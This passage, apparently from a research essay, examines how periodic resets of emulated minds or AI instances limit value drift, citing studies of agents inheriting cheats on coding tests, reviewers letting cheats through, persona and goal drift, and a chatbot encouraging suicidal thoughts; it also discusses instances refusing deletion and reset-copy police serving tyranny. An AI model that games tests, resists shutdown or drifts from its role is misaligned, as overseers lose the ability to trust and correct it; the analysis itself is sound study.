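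Drift can also return less visibly, through data that seems unrelated to the trait it carries. Researchers told one model to love cats and had it write lists of three-digit numbers. A second model trained on the lists sometimes came to prefer cats as well. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of answers about its favourite animal when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Because the student acquired the preference through training, this route mainly concerns operators who train new snapshots on old instances' output, rather than instances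 that only read a record.

### Cleaning the record and what it loses

An operator could reduce drift by restricting what each copy of the scholar passes on to the text of the articles, a citation for every claim and a yes or no on each open question. The telephone games support this, since chains that could only rephrase changed least. Such a form leaves little room for pleas or moods, but it also leaves out the reasons behind a clause, the advice that the interior minister bluffs, and the list of approaches that failed, so later copies will try some of those approaches again. Nor can it keep out a fault in the work itself. The cheats in Vaid's and Hu and colleagues' experiments spread through code, which the agents were supposed to share.

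Review before each handover can catch some of those faults. In Hu and colleagues' tests, asking agents to check their own code reduced cheating for every model, though most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so it may be better for operators to hide the test results from them. False rejections add up if each handover repeats the review. If reviewers wrongly discard 2% of sound notes each time, 36% are left after 50 handovers. Checking each note once, when a copy first writes it, avoids most of that loss.

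Bad work can still influence later agents after it is rejected if it stays in the record. Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. The reviewer and workers were the same model, so recognising a cheat in review did not stop the model from copying one. The timing of a warning also matters. After the same warning from a teammate, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but a constitution has no such tests, and a mistake in it may be discovered only in the first real emergency.

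Having every copy reread the original instructions and sources gives the chain a fixed reference. In the budget example, if every copy also reads the ministers' own letter, which favours B and is 90% reliable, the chance of holding B settles at 69% instead of 20%. With three independent letters, it rises above 99%. However, Menon and colleagues' agents drifted with their instructions in view, and making those instructions more explicit helped GPT-5-mini a great deal but most other models only slightly. Rereading the originals can also mislead a copy when the ministers have since changed their minds, or when an earlier copy found a real flaw in the commission. A copy that trusts the original letter over the notes will then reopen questions that others had rightly settled.

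The most drastic option is to delete the record at intervals. With the 1% leak and steady trend from the beginning of this section, deleting everything every 1,000 episodes keeps each copy within about 11 steps of the snapshot, which restores a roughly 9,000-fold reduction in drift. The operator loses up to 1,000 hours of notes each time. The operator loses less by keeping the finished articles and deleting only the commentary, but any drift in the articles stays. Deleting only the entries that reviewers reject would preserve even more, and Vaid names this as a question for future research.

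An empty record doesn't guarantee good conduct either. A third of Vaid's agents cheated in the first round of one experiment, before there was anything to copy, apparently because their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Deletion is also limited to the operator's own files. The ministers still remember what earlier copies promised them, and after a deletion the next copy has to negotiate without knowing about those promises.

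## Moral and political objections to ending and restarting instances

Deleting a copy, unlike deleting the notes it wrote, may amount to killing someone. One of Armstrong's readers raised this objection to the hourly resets in 2011, calling them "mass-murder". Armstrong agreed that the idea was hideous and would consider it only because everyone else's lives were at stake. That justification covers very few uses. It applies to Armstrong's scientist, who was supposed to save the world, but not to an operator who wants a chapter on fishing rights.

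The charge of killing assumes that an instance has experiences. Shulman leaves this open, because an emulation could do a person's job whether or not it has a mental life. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, assumes that emulations are conscious and should have human rights. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how advanced AI could make institutions last, warns that frequent resets would raise "severe ethical problems" for human minds, but suggests that people might design other AI systems that resets don't harm. An operator who wants a faithful emulation of the legal scholar can't use such a system instead, because the copy is useful only if its mind works like hers. A learned imitator is harder to judge, because it reproduces her conduct without reproducing her brain, and nobody knows whether it experiences anything.

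### Forgetting an evening

Another of Armstrong's readers thought a reset was more like surgery that removes a few memories from an unconscious patient, since the operator restarts the same mind immediately. According to Shulman, Hanson similarly suggested in 1994 that an emulation replaced by a copy from the night before may lose no more than someone who wakes with no memory of a night of drinking.

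Shulman supports this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of survival. Parfit held that what matters is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, rather than strict identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing from the age of ten, but she remembers being sixty, at sixty she remembered being forty, and so on back to ten.

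Suppose the operator saves the scholar's snapshot at nine o'clock, runs one instance until ten, deletes it and starts another. The new instance has her childhood memories, her training and her plans for the constitution, and lacks only the memory of that hour. The carouser's morning self is in the same position. If Relation R is what matters, whatever its cause, the two cases look alike. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain, or the same continuous process, will see a large difference, because the carouser has one brain throughout and the deleted instance has no future.

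Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller dies. Even those who think the traveller survives might object to resets, because the person who steps out of the teletransporter remembers stepping in, while no later instance remembers the deleted hour. Shulman also points out that the survey asked only about a person's descendants, not about "copy-siblings" who share an ancestor.

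The comparison with a lost evening also gets weaker as episodes get longer. The scholar would hardly mind forgetting an hour of drafting. But an instance that has spent 500 hours with the ministers may have made a friend, learned to read people who once baffled it, and changed its mind about federalism. A reset takes all of that away.

The preferable episode length depends on whether ending an instance counts as death or as forgetting. A job of 100,000 hours takes 100,000 endings with one-hour episodes and 2,500 with forty-hour ones, so anyone who counts each ending as a death should want longer episodes. Anyone who counts it as forgetting should want shorter ones, because less is forgotten each time. Short episodes also protect against drift, which gives the operator a motive to believe that endings are forgetting rather than death.

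Some people might accept deletion even if they don't believe they would survive it. Shulman imagines a soldier who is willing to die for her country and might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. This explains why an instance might cooperate. But the soldier still dies, and her willingness to die for her country doesn't give anyone the right to end her life for routine work.

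### Retirement instead of deletion

Protection against drift requires only that a fresh instance take over the work and that the old one stop influencing it. The operator doesn't have to delete the old instance, and could instead pause and store it, or retire it to run at a slow, cheap speed, as happens to some of Hanson's spurs. Karnofsky thinks the prospect of such a retirement might make people more comfortable about copying themselves for short jobs.

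The computing cost could be small. According to *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from a millionth of human speed to a million times it. If all 100,000 instances from the long job retired at a thousandth of human speed, they would together use as much computing as:

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 minds at human speed.

One worker at Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human uses ten times as much computing power. Memory is a bigger problem, because slowing a mind down doesn't reduce the memory it needs. At djbinder's estimate of three to five petabytes per brain, the retirees would fill 300 to 500 exabytes, unless the operator stored only each one's changes since the snapshot.

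Slow retirement also gives an instance less life than it may seem. If the computers keep running for a century, a retiree at that speed gets about 37 subjective days. Scott Alexander jokes in his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* that somebody will probably bomb the data centre within a couple of the retiree's subjective minutes.

Retiring instances instead of ending them also doesn't suit every use of resets. Shulman's treaty inspectors have to forget what they saw in a foreign laboratory, but a retired inspector would remember it. The operator would have to isolate that inspector, possibly permanently, from everyone who might want the secret, which would be imprisonment even in comfortable conditions.

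### What a volunteer can agree to

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist, including when those lives will end. The scholar could agree on Monday to one-hour episodes, and every instance would wake remembering that she had agreed, whereas no human child can agree to the terms of its life beforehand. But in Hanson's example, an emulation's life ends when it can no longer pay to keep running, so it has some chance of postponing the end by earning more. An instance can do nothing to postpone an hourly reset.

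Suppose that after fifty minutes an instance says it no longer wants to end. The operator can't tell from this alone whether the instance's values have drifted or whether it has learned something about endings that the scholar didn't know on Monday. If the operator always honours the refusal, a drifted instance can keep running by objecting. If the operator never does, it holds the instance to the scholar's agreement even though the instance has withdrawn it, and the usual reason for respecting consent, that people can judge their own interests, no longer applies.

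Retirement could resolve this dilemma by letting an instance refuse deletion but not the loss of its job. The operator would still replace every worker on time, and would learn how often the scholar's copies change their minds. If one in a hundred refused deletion, the long job would produce about 1,000 refusals, which would be good evidence that the scholar had misjudged what she was agreeing to.

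Trial runs before the main snapshot would help her judge only if she learned how they went. A reset would pass nothing on to her, so she would have to watch a recording or talk to the trial copy before it retired. Later she could watch recordings of working instances and withdraw her permission for new ones. However, *The Age of Em* predicts that the first scans will destroy the brain, in which case she would not be alive to withdraw permission.

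Operators could also obtain agreement too easily. The Slate Star Codex review describes a "trunk" emulation that takes a holiday every day. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers constant holidays and works cheerfully, though it will never have another holiday. Its good mood is real, but its memories give it a false picture of its future.

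Selection makes willingness even weaker evidence. Alexander observes that it hardly matters whether the relaxed view of deletion is true, because some emulations will hold it and they will be the ones who volunteer. An operator could also train copies to be more willing, and Shulman argues that even an emulation that cares only about its own descendants would want this. If it expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, it best serves its own wishes if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself. A workforce chosen and trained this way would not complain about resets, and its silence would be very weak evidence about whether resets are wrong.

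### Changes a person would welcome

Even if ending an instance kills no one, resets may keep a mind from improving. Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes building AI that serves a person by gradually learning to emulate them. Wyeth suspects that an emulation would drift from its original over time unless someone worked to prevent it. A commenter agreed, noting that their own values had changed in ten years and that a faster copy would diverge much sooner. A defender of the essay replied that people usually endorse how their values change, so the divergence might not be bad.

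The reader thought this feeling was mostly hindsight. They attributed about 70% of it to the tautology that people value whatever they value now, 20% to the habit of justifying past decisions, and 10% to real consistency, in which the earlier self, if asked, would have preferred the later values. They could imagine a version of themselves after hundreds of years that they would find horrifying.

The defender insisted that their past self would approve of them. The reader suggested that at four or five, the defender would have wanted to spend all the money on sweets and toys. The defender answered that they had wanted to play with swords and still wanted to, and that minds are much more stable after childhood. The reader agreed that preferences become more stable with age but thought that they still change over decades, and that even older people are bad at predicting what they will want.

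The percentages are guesses, and both sides were arguing from memory. With emulations, an operator could start an instance from the old snapshot and ask the earlier self directly. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a similar test for drift. If a less-informed copy hears a fair summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and is confident that the reasoning breaks a rule that was never meant to be broken, something has probably gone wrong. It is also a warning sign if a copy's conclusion depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, so an institution could brief several copies in different orders and have them compare their views.

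If a new instance learns about earlier episodes only from a summary, the old snapshot can reject any change in view, and some good changes may not fit into a summary. Suppose the scholar being imitated has always assumed that voters need a fixed address, and so has never thought of the country's nomadic herders as an electorate. An instance hears a herder explain what this has done to his family and is troubled. But much of what it knows about electoral law rests on the assumption, and thinking it through would take weeks of reading and argument. The episode ends ten minutes later. The next instance finds a note that herders object to article twelve and adds it to a list of forty other objections, without reconsidering the assumption.

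A short episode blocks slow changes of mind but allows fast ones. A thousand instances could each have that first moment of doubt without any of them getting further, while a slick memorandum can change an instance's mind in five minutes. The slow changes may include most of those that the scholar would later be glad of. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will lie less and become more trusting, conscientious and open as they grow older. An operator who restarts a forty-year-old mind every hour never benefits from the changes that further ageing would bring.

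*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its methods for preventing drift would also block changes that come from reflection. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to let its systems consider troubling arguments. Its values might then stay fixed even if reflection would show them to be incoherent.

The best reply is to separate reflection from work. Karnofsky suggests that emulations could send copies away to study questions such as what they want in life, then compare how copies with different experiences reached different answers. The scholar's operator could let a few instances think for years, without doing any drafting, and have them report to the living scholar or to parliament. The working instances would still restart every hour, and the operator would replace their snapshot only when people outside the system were persuaded that the new one was better.

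This plan depends on who does the reflecting. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay warned that some emulations might be unable or unwilling to make the philosophical progress they needed. The defender proposed uploading philosophically competent people first. The commenter replied that this group would include a far higher share of atheists than the public does, and that many people would object to being represented by it. The defender also doubted that even one person would always reach the same values through reflection. If not, several reflecting copies of the scholar might return with different constitutions, and someone would have to choose among them.

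### Who chooses the snapshot

An instance that never drifts keeps the snapshot's values, whether good or bad. Shulman describes an army, a police force and a bureaucracy staffed by billions of regularly reset copies of a few saved states. There could be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. Shulman thinks a government could use this system to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

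Resets make the second outcome worse because they remove some of the ways tyrannies have ended. Many governments have fallen when their own soldiers launched a coup or stood aside for one. *AGI and Lock-in* reports economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. That kind of disillusionment takes years, so an instance that works as a police officer and restarts every hour can't develop it. If one instance refuses an order to fire on a crowd, its replacement starts with no memory of the crowd, and the operator's software may log the refusal as drift.

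Caplan also argues that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An emulated dictator would not age. But *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, a dictator would gain more from having followers who never change than from not ageing.

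Karnofsky worries about a more direct use, in which the software resets citizens as well as officials. Whoever builds a virtual world for a community could program it to return to an earlier state, people included, whenever somebody new takes power or a different religion becomes dominant. If voters removed their president, the software could return them to a time before the election, with no memory of the vote. If chance plays some part in events, the software could repeat the election until the president won. A president with a 10% chance of winning each time would need ten elections on average, and the citizens would remember only the last one.

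Like Shulman, Karnofsky notes that the same power could protect people, for example by ensuring that no dictator ever gains control. *AGI and Lock-in* goes further and suggests that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. It favours institutions that resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as votes or moral reflection.

Hanson doubts that stable copies would lead to total control. On Overcoming Bias he points out that organisms and firms share values well on a small scale, while nations and species do so badly. He sees no reason to think that emulations would go beyond somewhat larger organisations to a single one that runs the world. A central mind that allows only brief copies would also innovate less, because nobody could easily merge what the copies had learned in different jobs. But an oppressive government could ruin its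 subjects' lives without being efficient or ruling the whole planet, and Hanson himself expects in *The Age of Em* that strong central rulers will be more feasible among emulations, partly because they can give trusted positions to short-lived copies of themselves.

War might also become more tempting. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would completely destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Such losses would be catastrophic for ordinary people, but for a population that deletes and replaces its members every day, they would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs" once the spoils had paid for new hardware.

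One safeguard is to copy many different people. The defender of Wyeth's essay wanted more than ten at first and eventually perhaps everyone, so that if some turned out to be cruel, the others could band together and enforce rules. Another commenter doubted that this would protect emulations on private servers. They argued that democracies stay stable partly because citizens could overthrow the government, which software on somebody else's computer can't do. The defender replied that people would work hard on a plan once the technology came close. They may, but short-lived instances would be especially poor at banding together, because they would have only an hour to find allies and would then forget them.

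The rules for choosing the snapshot would therefore belong in the constitution that the scholar's copies are drafting. The constitution could let parliament replace the snapshot behind the police by a two-thirds vote, and forbid the president to replace it alone. Such a clause would work only if the officers would obey parliament against the president who appointed them. Parliament would have to test for that before the first officer started work, because an officer loyal only to the president would still be loyal only to the president after every reset.

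## How much conduct and values shift within one episode

An operator can use tests on the first officer, or the first legal scholar, to predict later conduct only while each instance stays close to its snapshot. A time limit helps if change builds up during a run and is still small when the run ends. It helps much less if most of the change comes in the first ten minutes, or if the change depends on whom the instance meets rather than how long it works. Nobody can study this in an emulation yet, so the evidence comes from people and from language models that have to keep to a role or a goal.

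### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this covertly, at most once per conversation and only when the topic came up naturally. The other users kept an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

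The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open argument moved it by 0.36. If the answers had been votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hints would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21. The shift from the hints is small enough to be due to chance.

Four in ten users in the hint group never received a hint, and the sentences about basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 among people who did receive the covert arguments. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up in the effect.

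This suggests that what an instance encounters can affect its conduct and values more than how long it runs. An instance of the scholar that drafts alone for forty hours may change less than one that talks with a persuasive minister for twenty minutes. If so, the scholar's operator should limit each instance's meetings as well as its running time.

A few minutes of conversation can shift a person's political preferences. AEI, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments during elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points. An episode short enough to prevent such shifts would be too short for the scholar to finish a twenty-minute briefing.

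Some of the effect wears off. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Users' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, though conversations meant to strengthen those beliefs had no detectable effect.

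Very short episodes leave little time for this fading. Suppose a copy of the scholar hears the minister's case at 9:10 and drafts the clause at 9:30. The argument's influence is probably near its peak when the copy writes, and the reset at 10:00 comes too late to affect the clause. A scholar who kept working could reread the draft a week later, when some of the influence had worn off.

### Judges before and after a break

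People's conduct can also change within hours when nobody is trying to persuade them. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied Israeli parole hearings in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011). Two food breaks divided each judge's day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School (2011).

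If breaks caused the recovery, this is good evidence for letting workers rest but weak evidence for resetting them, because the judges recovered without forgetting the morning's cases. An operator whose scholar gets harsher when tired could give her a subjective lunch break, which would take an hour of computing but let her keep everything she had learned.

The causal reading is doubtful, though. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in 2011 that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner argued in 2016 that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly quick refusals for the end of the session. Sessions also varied in length, so the last data points rest on fewer cases, as National Geographic's *Justice is served,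 but more so after lunch* notes.

The same mistake is possible with imitations. If the scholar's copies write stricter clauses in the last ten minutes of an hour, they may be tired, or they may have left the hardest clauses until last. The operator can tell which by giving the same clause to some copies at the start of the hour and to others at the end.

### Losing a role

A language model that imitates the scholar can also stop acting like her without being persuaded or tired. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed how quickly older chatbots stopped following an instruction. The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always answering in French or always sounding joyful. Then they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a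 test question, and had a program score the answer.

In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and started following its partner's. An imitation of a scholar that failed in this way while talking to an interior minister would sound like the minister by the end of the morning.

Li and colleagues examined whether the drift could be explained by the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier piece of text when it writes the next word. In a smaller version of the model, the share of attention on the instruction dropped each time the partner spoke and stayed roughly level while the model wrote its own reply. The researchers showed that attention and obedience to the instruction fall together, but not that one causes the other. If falling attention does cause the drift, a copy that drafts alone should keep its role longer than one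 that negotiates.

The subject of the conversation also matters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and as they acted as their usual helpful assistant. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gives a direction, the "assistant axis", which the researchers can use to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character.

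Simulated users held conversations of up to 15 turns with each model. The models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation, a model ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This looks more like a response to what the model has just read than gradual drift. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they shape what the user writes next.

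The assistant axis can't show whether an imitation still resembles the scholar. A model playing her starts some distance from its usual character, and it might fail by drifting back into a polite assistant who knows a lot of law, which would look like an improvement on the axis.

### Sessions of thousands of steps

Conversations of fifteen turns are short compared with a working day. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. The longest ran to 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied the state of a session at a chosen point, asked the copy a question about itself, and then deleted the copy, so that no test affected the original session or later tests. This applies Shulman's method of testing disposable copies in the middle of a job.

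One question was about the model's favourite programming language. Without the real session, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python and explain why. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. The researchers compared these scores with the tested model's scores after meaningless filler of the same length.

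In the main experiment, 23 models each continued from the same coding session of 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler. Averaged over 12 points in the session, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. Newer models varied just as much in tests added in September 2026, where Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

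Across all 57 sessions, the shift had appeared by the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way in, and then shrank slightly. A closer look at the start of the main session showed that some models shifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely at all. Real work from an unrelated session had a similar effect. Having any real work in context seems to change how these models talk, and more hours of it seem to add little.

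If an imitation behaved like this, ending its episodes after one hour instead of eight would prevent almost none of the change. The table uses made-up figures to show how much the shape of the change matters. In both rows, an instance moves 8 points from the snapshot over eight hours:

| How the change arrives | Distance after 1 hour | Average distance over 8 hours without a reset | Average distance over 8 hours with hourly resets |
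|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point every hour | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| All 8 points in the first six minutes, at a steady rate | 8 | about 7.9 | 7.6 |

Ding and colleagues measured a change in manner, not in loyalty, and the models rarely forgot that they were AI systems. The size of the shift is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's average drop over all the sessions was only 0.165 points, and judges from five model families disagreed about whether there was a drop at all. The judges agreed more about which models shifted most.

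### Losing a goal

*Technical Report* tested how well four older models kept to a goal within a single run of the simulated investment fund, which other researchers later used to study drift inherited from other agents. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, and stakeholders sent messages pressing for lower emissions, the drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. When the goal was lower emissions and the pressure was for profit, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

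In one version of the experiment, the agent's lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit to raise money. The longer it pursued profit, the worse it was at switching back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still invested new money correctly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), though it sometimes failed to sell all of its old stocks.

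Replacing the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length removed most of the drift, so length alone was not the main cause. In a test that replaced only the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to be copying their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

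A copy of the scholar could fall into the same habit. After conceding thirty small points to the ministers, it might concede the thirty-first out of habit. Resets work best against this kind of change because it grows with the length of the run, and a fresh instance starts without the habit unless the record includes a transcript of the concessions. Menon and colleagues found that newer models resist this change better in the same fund.

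### What happened when researchers restored the starting point

None of these experiments on roles and goals ended a session and gave the unfinished work to a fresh one. Most of the remedies left the session running and tried to bring the model back:

| Experiment | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Repeating the original instruction during the conversation | Better obedience, especially in later turns, but less room in the context window and lower scores on a knowledge test |
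| Lu and colleagues | Keeping internal activity within the assistant's usual range | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get them, with no loss of ability |
| Ding and colleagues | Compressing the session's history | Almost no change (0.03 points on average over 169 compressions) |
| Ding and colleagues | One reminder of about 78 tokens | Scores close to the maximum for nearly every model |
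| *Technical Report* | Stating the goal more forcefully at the outset | Very little drift under pressure, but substantial drift in most models that had to switch goals |

The failure of compression suggests that resets may also fail if the new instance receives a detailed record. When a coding agent's context window fills up, the software replaces much of the history with a shorter version and the agent carries on, which is similar to starting a new instance with such a record. If an account of real work is enough to cause the shift, the new instance will shift as soon as it has read the record. Vaid's experiment was more encouraging, because fresh agents that received only written notes showed little of the earlier agents' habit of cheating.

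The reminder's success suggests that a full reset may often be unnecessary. A fresh copy of the scholar spends twenty minutes on its briefing, whereas a model reads the 78-token reminder almost instantly. But Ding and colleagues found that when models had to answer in a strict format, an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked about as well, so the interruption may matter more than the reminder's content. The reminder also told models that they were AI assistants without preferences, so an operator would have to write and test a different one for the scholar.

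### A cap of five questions

Microsoft capped the length of users' conversations with its Bing search engine's chatbot in February 2023, soon after adding the chatbot. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, reported that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into answers that did not match its intended tone. Microsoft thought very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering.

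In a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced limits of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the context. Microsoft expected little inconvenience, because the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns.

Many users wanted longer chats back. Within days, Microsoft said it had set the limit in response to "a handful of cases", and that its own testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. It soon raised the limit to six turns, then eight, as gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported. My TechDecisions reported a plan to raise the daily limit to 100.

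The Bing cap caused little disruption because a search rarely depends on the one before it. Each stage of a negotiation over a constitution builds on earlier ones, so the same limit would disrupt the work of the scholar's operator far more. The cap was also set at only a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble. Few operators with long projects could work within so wide a margin, and the pressure from users shows that it is hard to keep even where most people don't need longer sessions.

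### When a fresh start removes the warning signs

In August 2025, OpenAI described a more serious failure in *Helping people when they need it most*, a response to cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the post: "As the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules after many messages over a long time.

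A fresh session might bring back the correct first answer, but it would also remove the earlier messages that show how much danger the person is in. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced changes that, unlike a reset, help the model notice risk that emerges over time by picking up subtle or evolving cues.

The scholar's copies could face the same conflict. A minister who wants to weaken the courts might ask for ten harmless amendments in ten separate hours. A scholar who remembered all ten might see the pattern, but ten fresh copies would each see one reasonable request, and each could behave exactly as she would have in that hour.

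### A faulty copy and a change of mind

The changes described so far are of two kinds. A language model imitating the scholar makes an error if it starts to talk like a customer-service assistant, because she would not do that. But if the copy hears a good argument for a stronger presidency and changes its mind as she would have, it has imitated her correctly. The persuasion experiments are evidence about how people change their minds, while the experiments on roles mostly show models failing to stay in character, which is a problem for learned imitators. An emulation isn't playing a role, so it probably wouldn't fail that way, though errors in the simulation could still distort how it learns.

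Common measurements don't separate these two kinds of change. *SPASM* (2026), for example, proposes a test for language models that play invented people. The tester asks the imitation questions such as what motivates it at this stage of its life, both before and during a conversation. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates:

drift at time t = distance between the answer at time t and the answer at the start

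The distance grows whether the scholar's copy forgets who it is or finds a new purpose in the herders' cause, so the test would count both as drift.

Comparing the copy with the living scholar would separate them. Suppose that both spend an hour with the same minister, and that the copy's support for a strong presidency rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale while hers rises by 6. Then:

10 points of change = 6 points that the scholar shares + 4 points of imitation error

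A reset removes all 10 points. If the minister made a good case, the operator loses 6 points of learning along with the 4 points of error. If the minister tricked them both, the operator is glad to lose all 10, so a faithful change is not always a good one. Either way, the next copy to meet the minister will probably move the same 10 points again.

The comparison is hard to do well because the operator can run the copy's hour a hundred times and take an average, but the scholar can hear the minister for the first time only once. A difference of 4 points could just reflect her sceptical mood that morning. The operator would need many people and their copies, or many different hours with the same person, to tell error from ordinary variation. If the scan destroyed her brain, the comparison is impossible.

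No one has measured how a faithful imitation of a person changes over long subjective time. The persuasion experiment followed real people for eight weeks. The sessions of thousands of steps were run with ordinary AI assistants, and nobody knows how many subjective hours such a session would represent. An operator can't determine from this evidence whether the right limit for the scholar is an hour, a week or a year.

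An operator who had a faithful copy could begin to measure these shifts with Ding and colleagues' method. During trial runs, the operator would save a copy of the working scholar after one minute, ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week. Each saved copy would answer the same set of dilemmas before the operator retired it, and the operator would compare its answers with those of copies started from the original snapshot. If the answers changed within ten minutes and then stayed the same, shorter episodes would bring little benefit, and the operator should look at what the briefing contains. If the answers were stable for a day and then began to change, a limit of one day would be reasonable. The trials would have to include ministers who argue as well as the real ones do, because a week of quiet drafting would reveal little about how the scholar changes during an hour of hard negotiation.

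## How much work survives being split across workers and sessions

If trials like these pointed to a limit of one hour, the operator would still need to know how much of the job the scholar's copies could do in one-hour turns. Nobody can test this with emulations, but researchers have split puzzles and arguments among people, hospitals split each patient's care across shifts, and software companies restart language models partway through projects.

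### Ten minutes per programmer

The closest human test is a relay that Ought ran from September to November 2018, described in *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020). Each player worked for ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. A new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over the shared notes and code. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

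The 103 volunteers worked on 40 problems for a total of 48 hours and solved four. The average of 72 minutes per problem seems long enough for one person to have solved many of them, but the turns were spread unevenly, and 15 problems got at most 50 minutes each. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than people working alone. They ran no matched comparison, and the choice of problems, the teams or the software may explain part of the failure.

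One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading it. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific job to do. On one problem about prime numbers, for example, the notes asked for a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

Players found it harder to correct inherited mistakes than to continue inherited tasks. In the longest chain, 41 players worked for nearly seven hours in total, but one wrong line of code was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which took longer than the ten minutes each player had.

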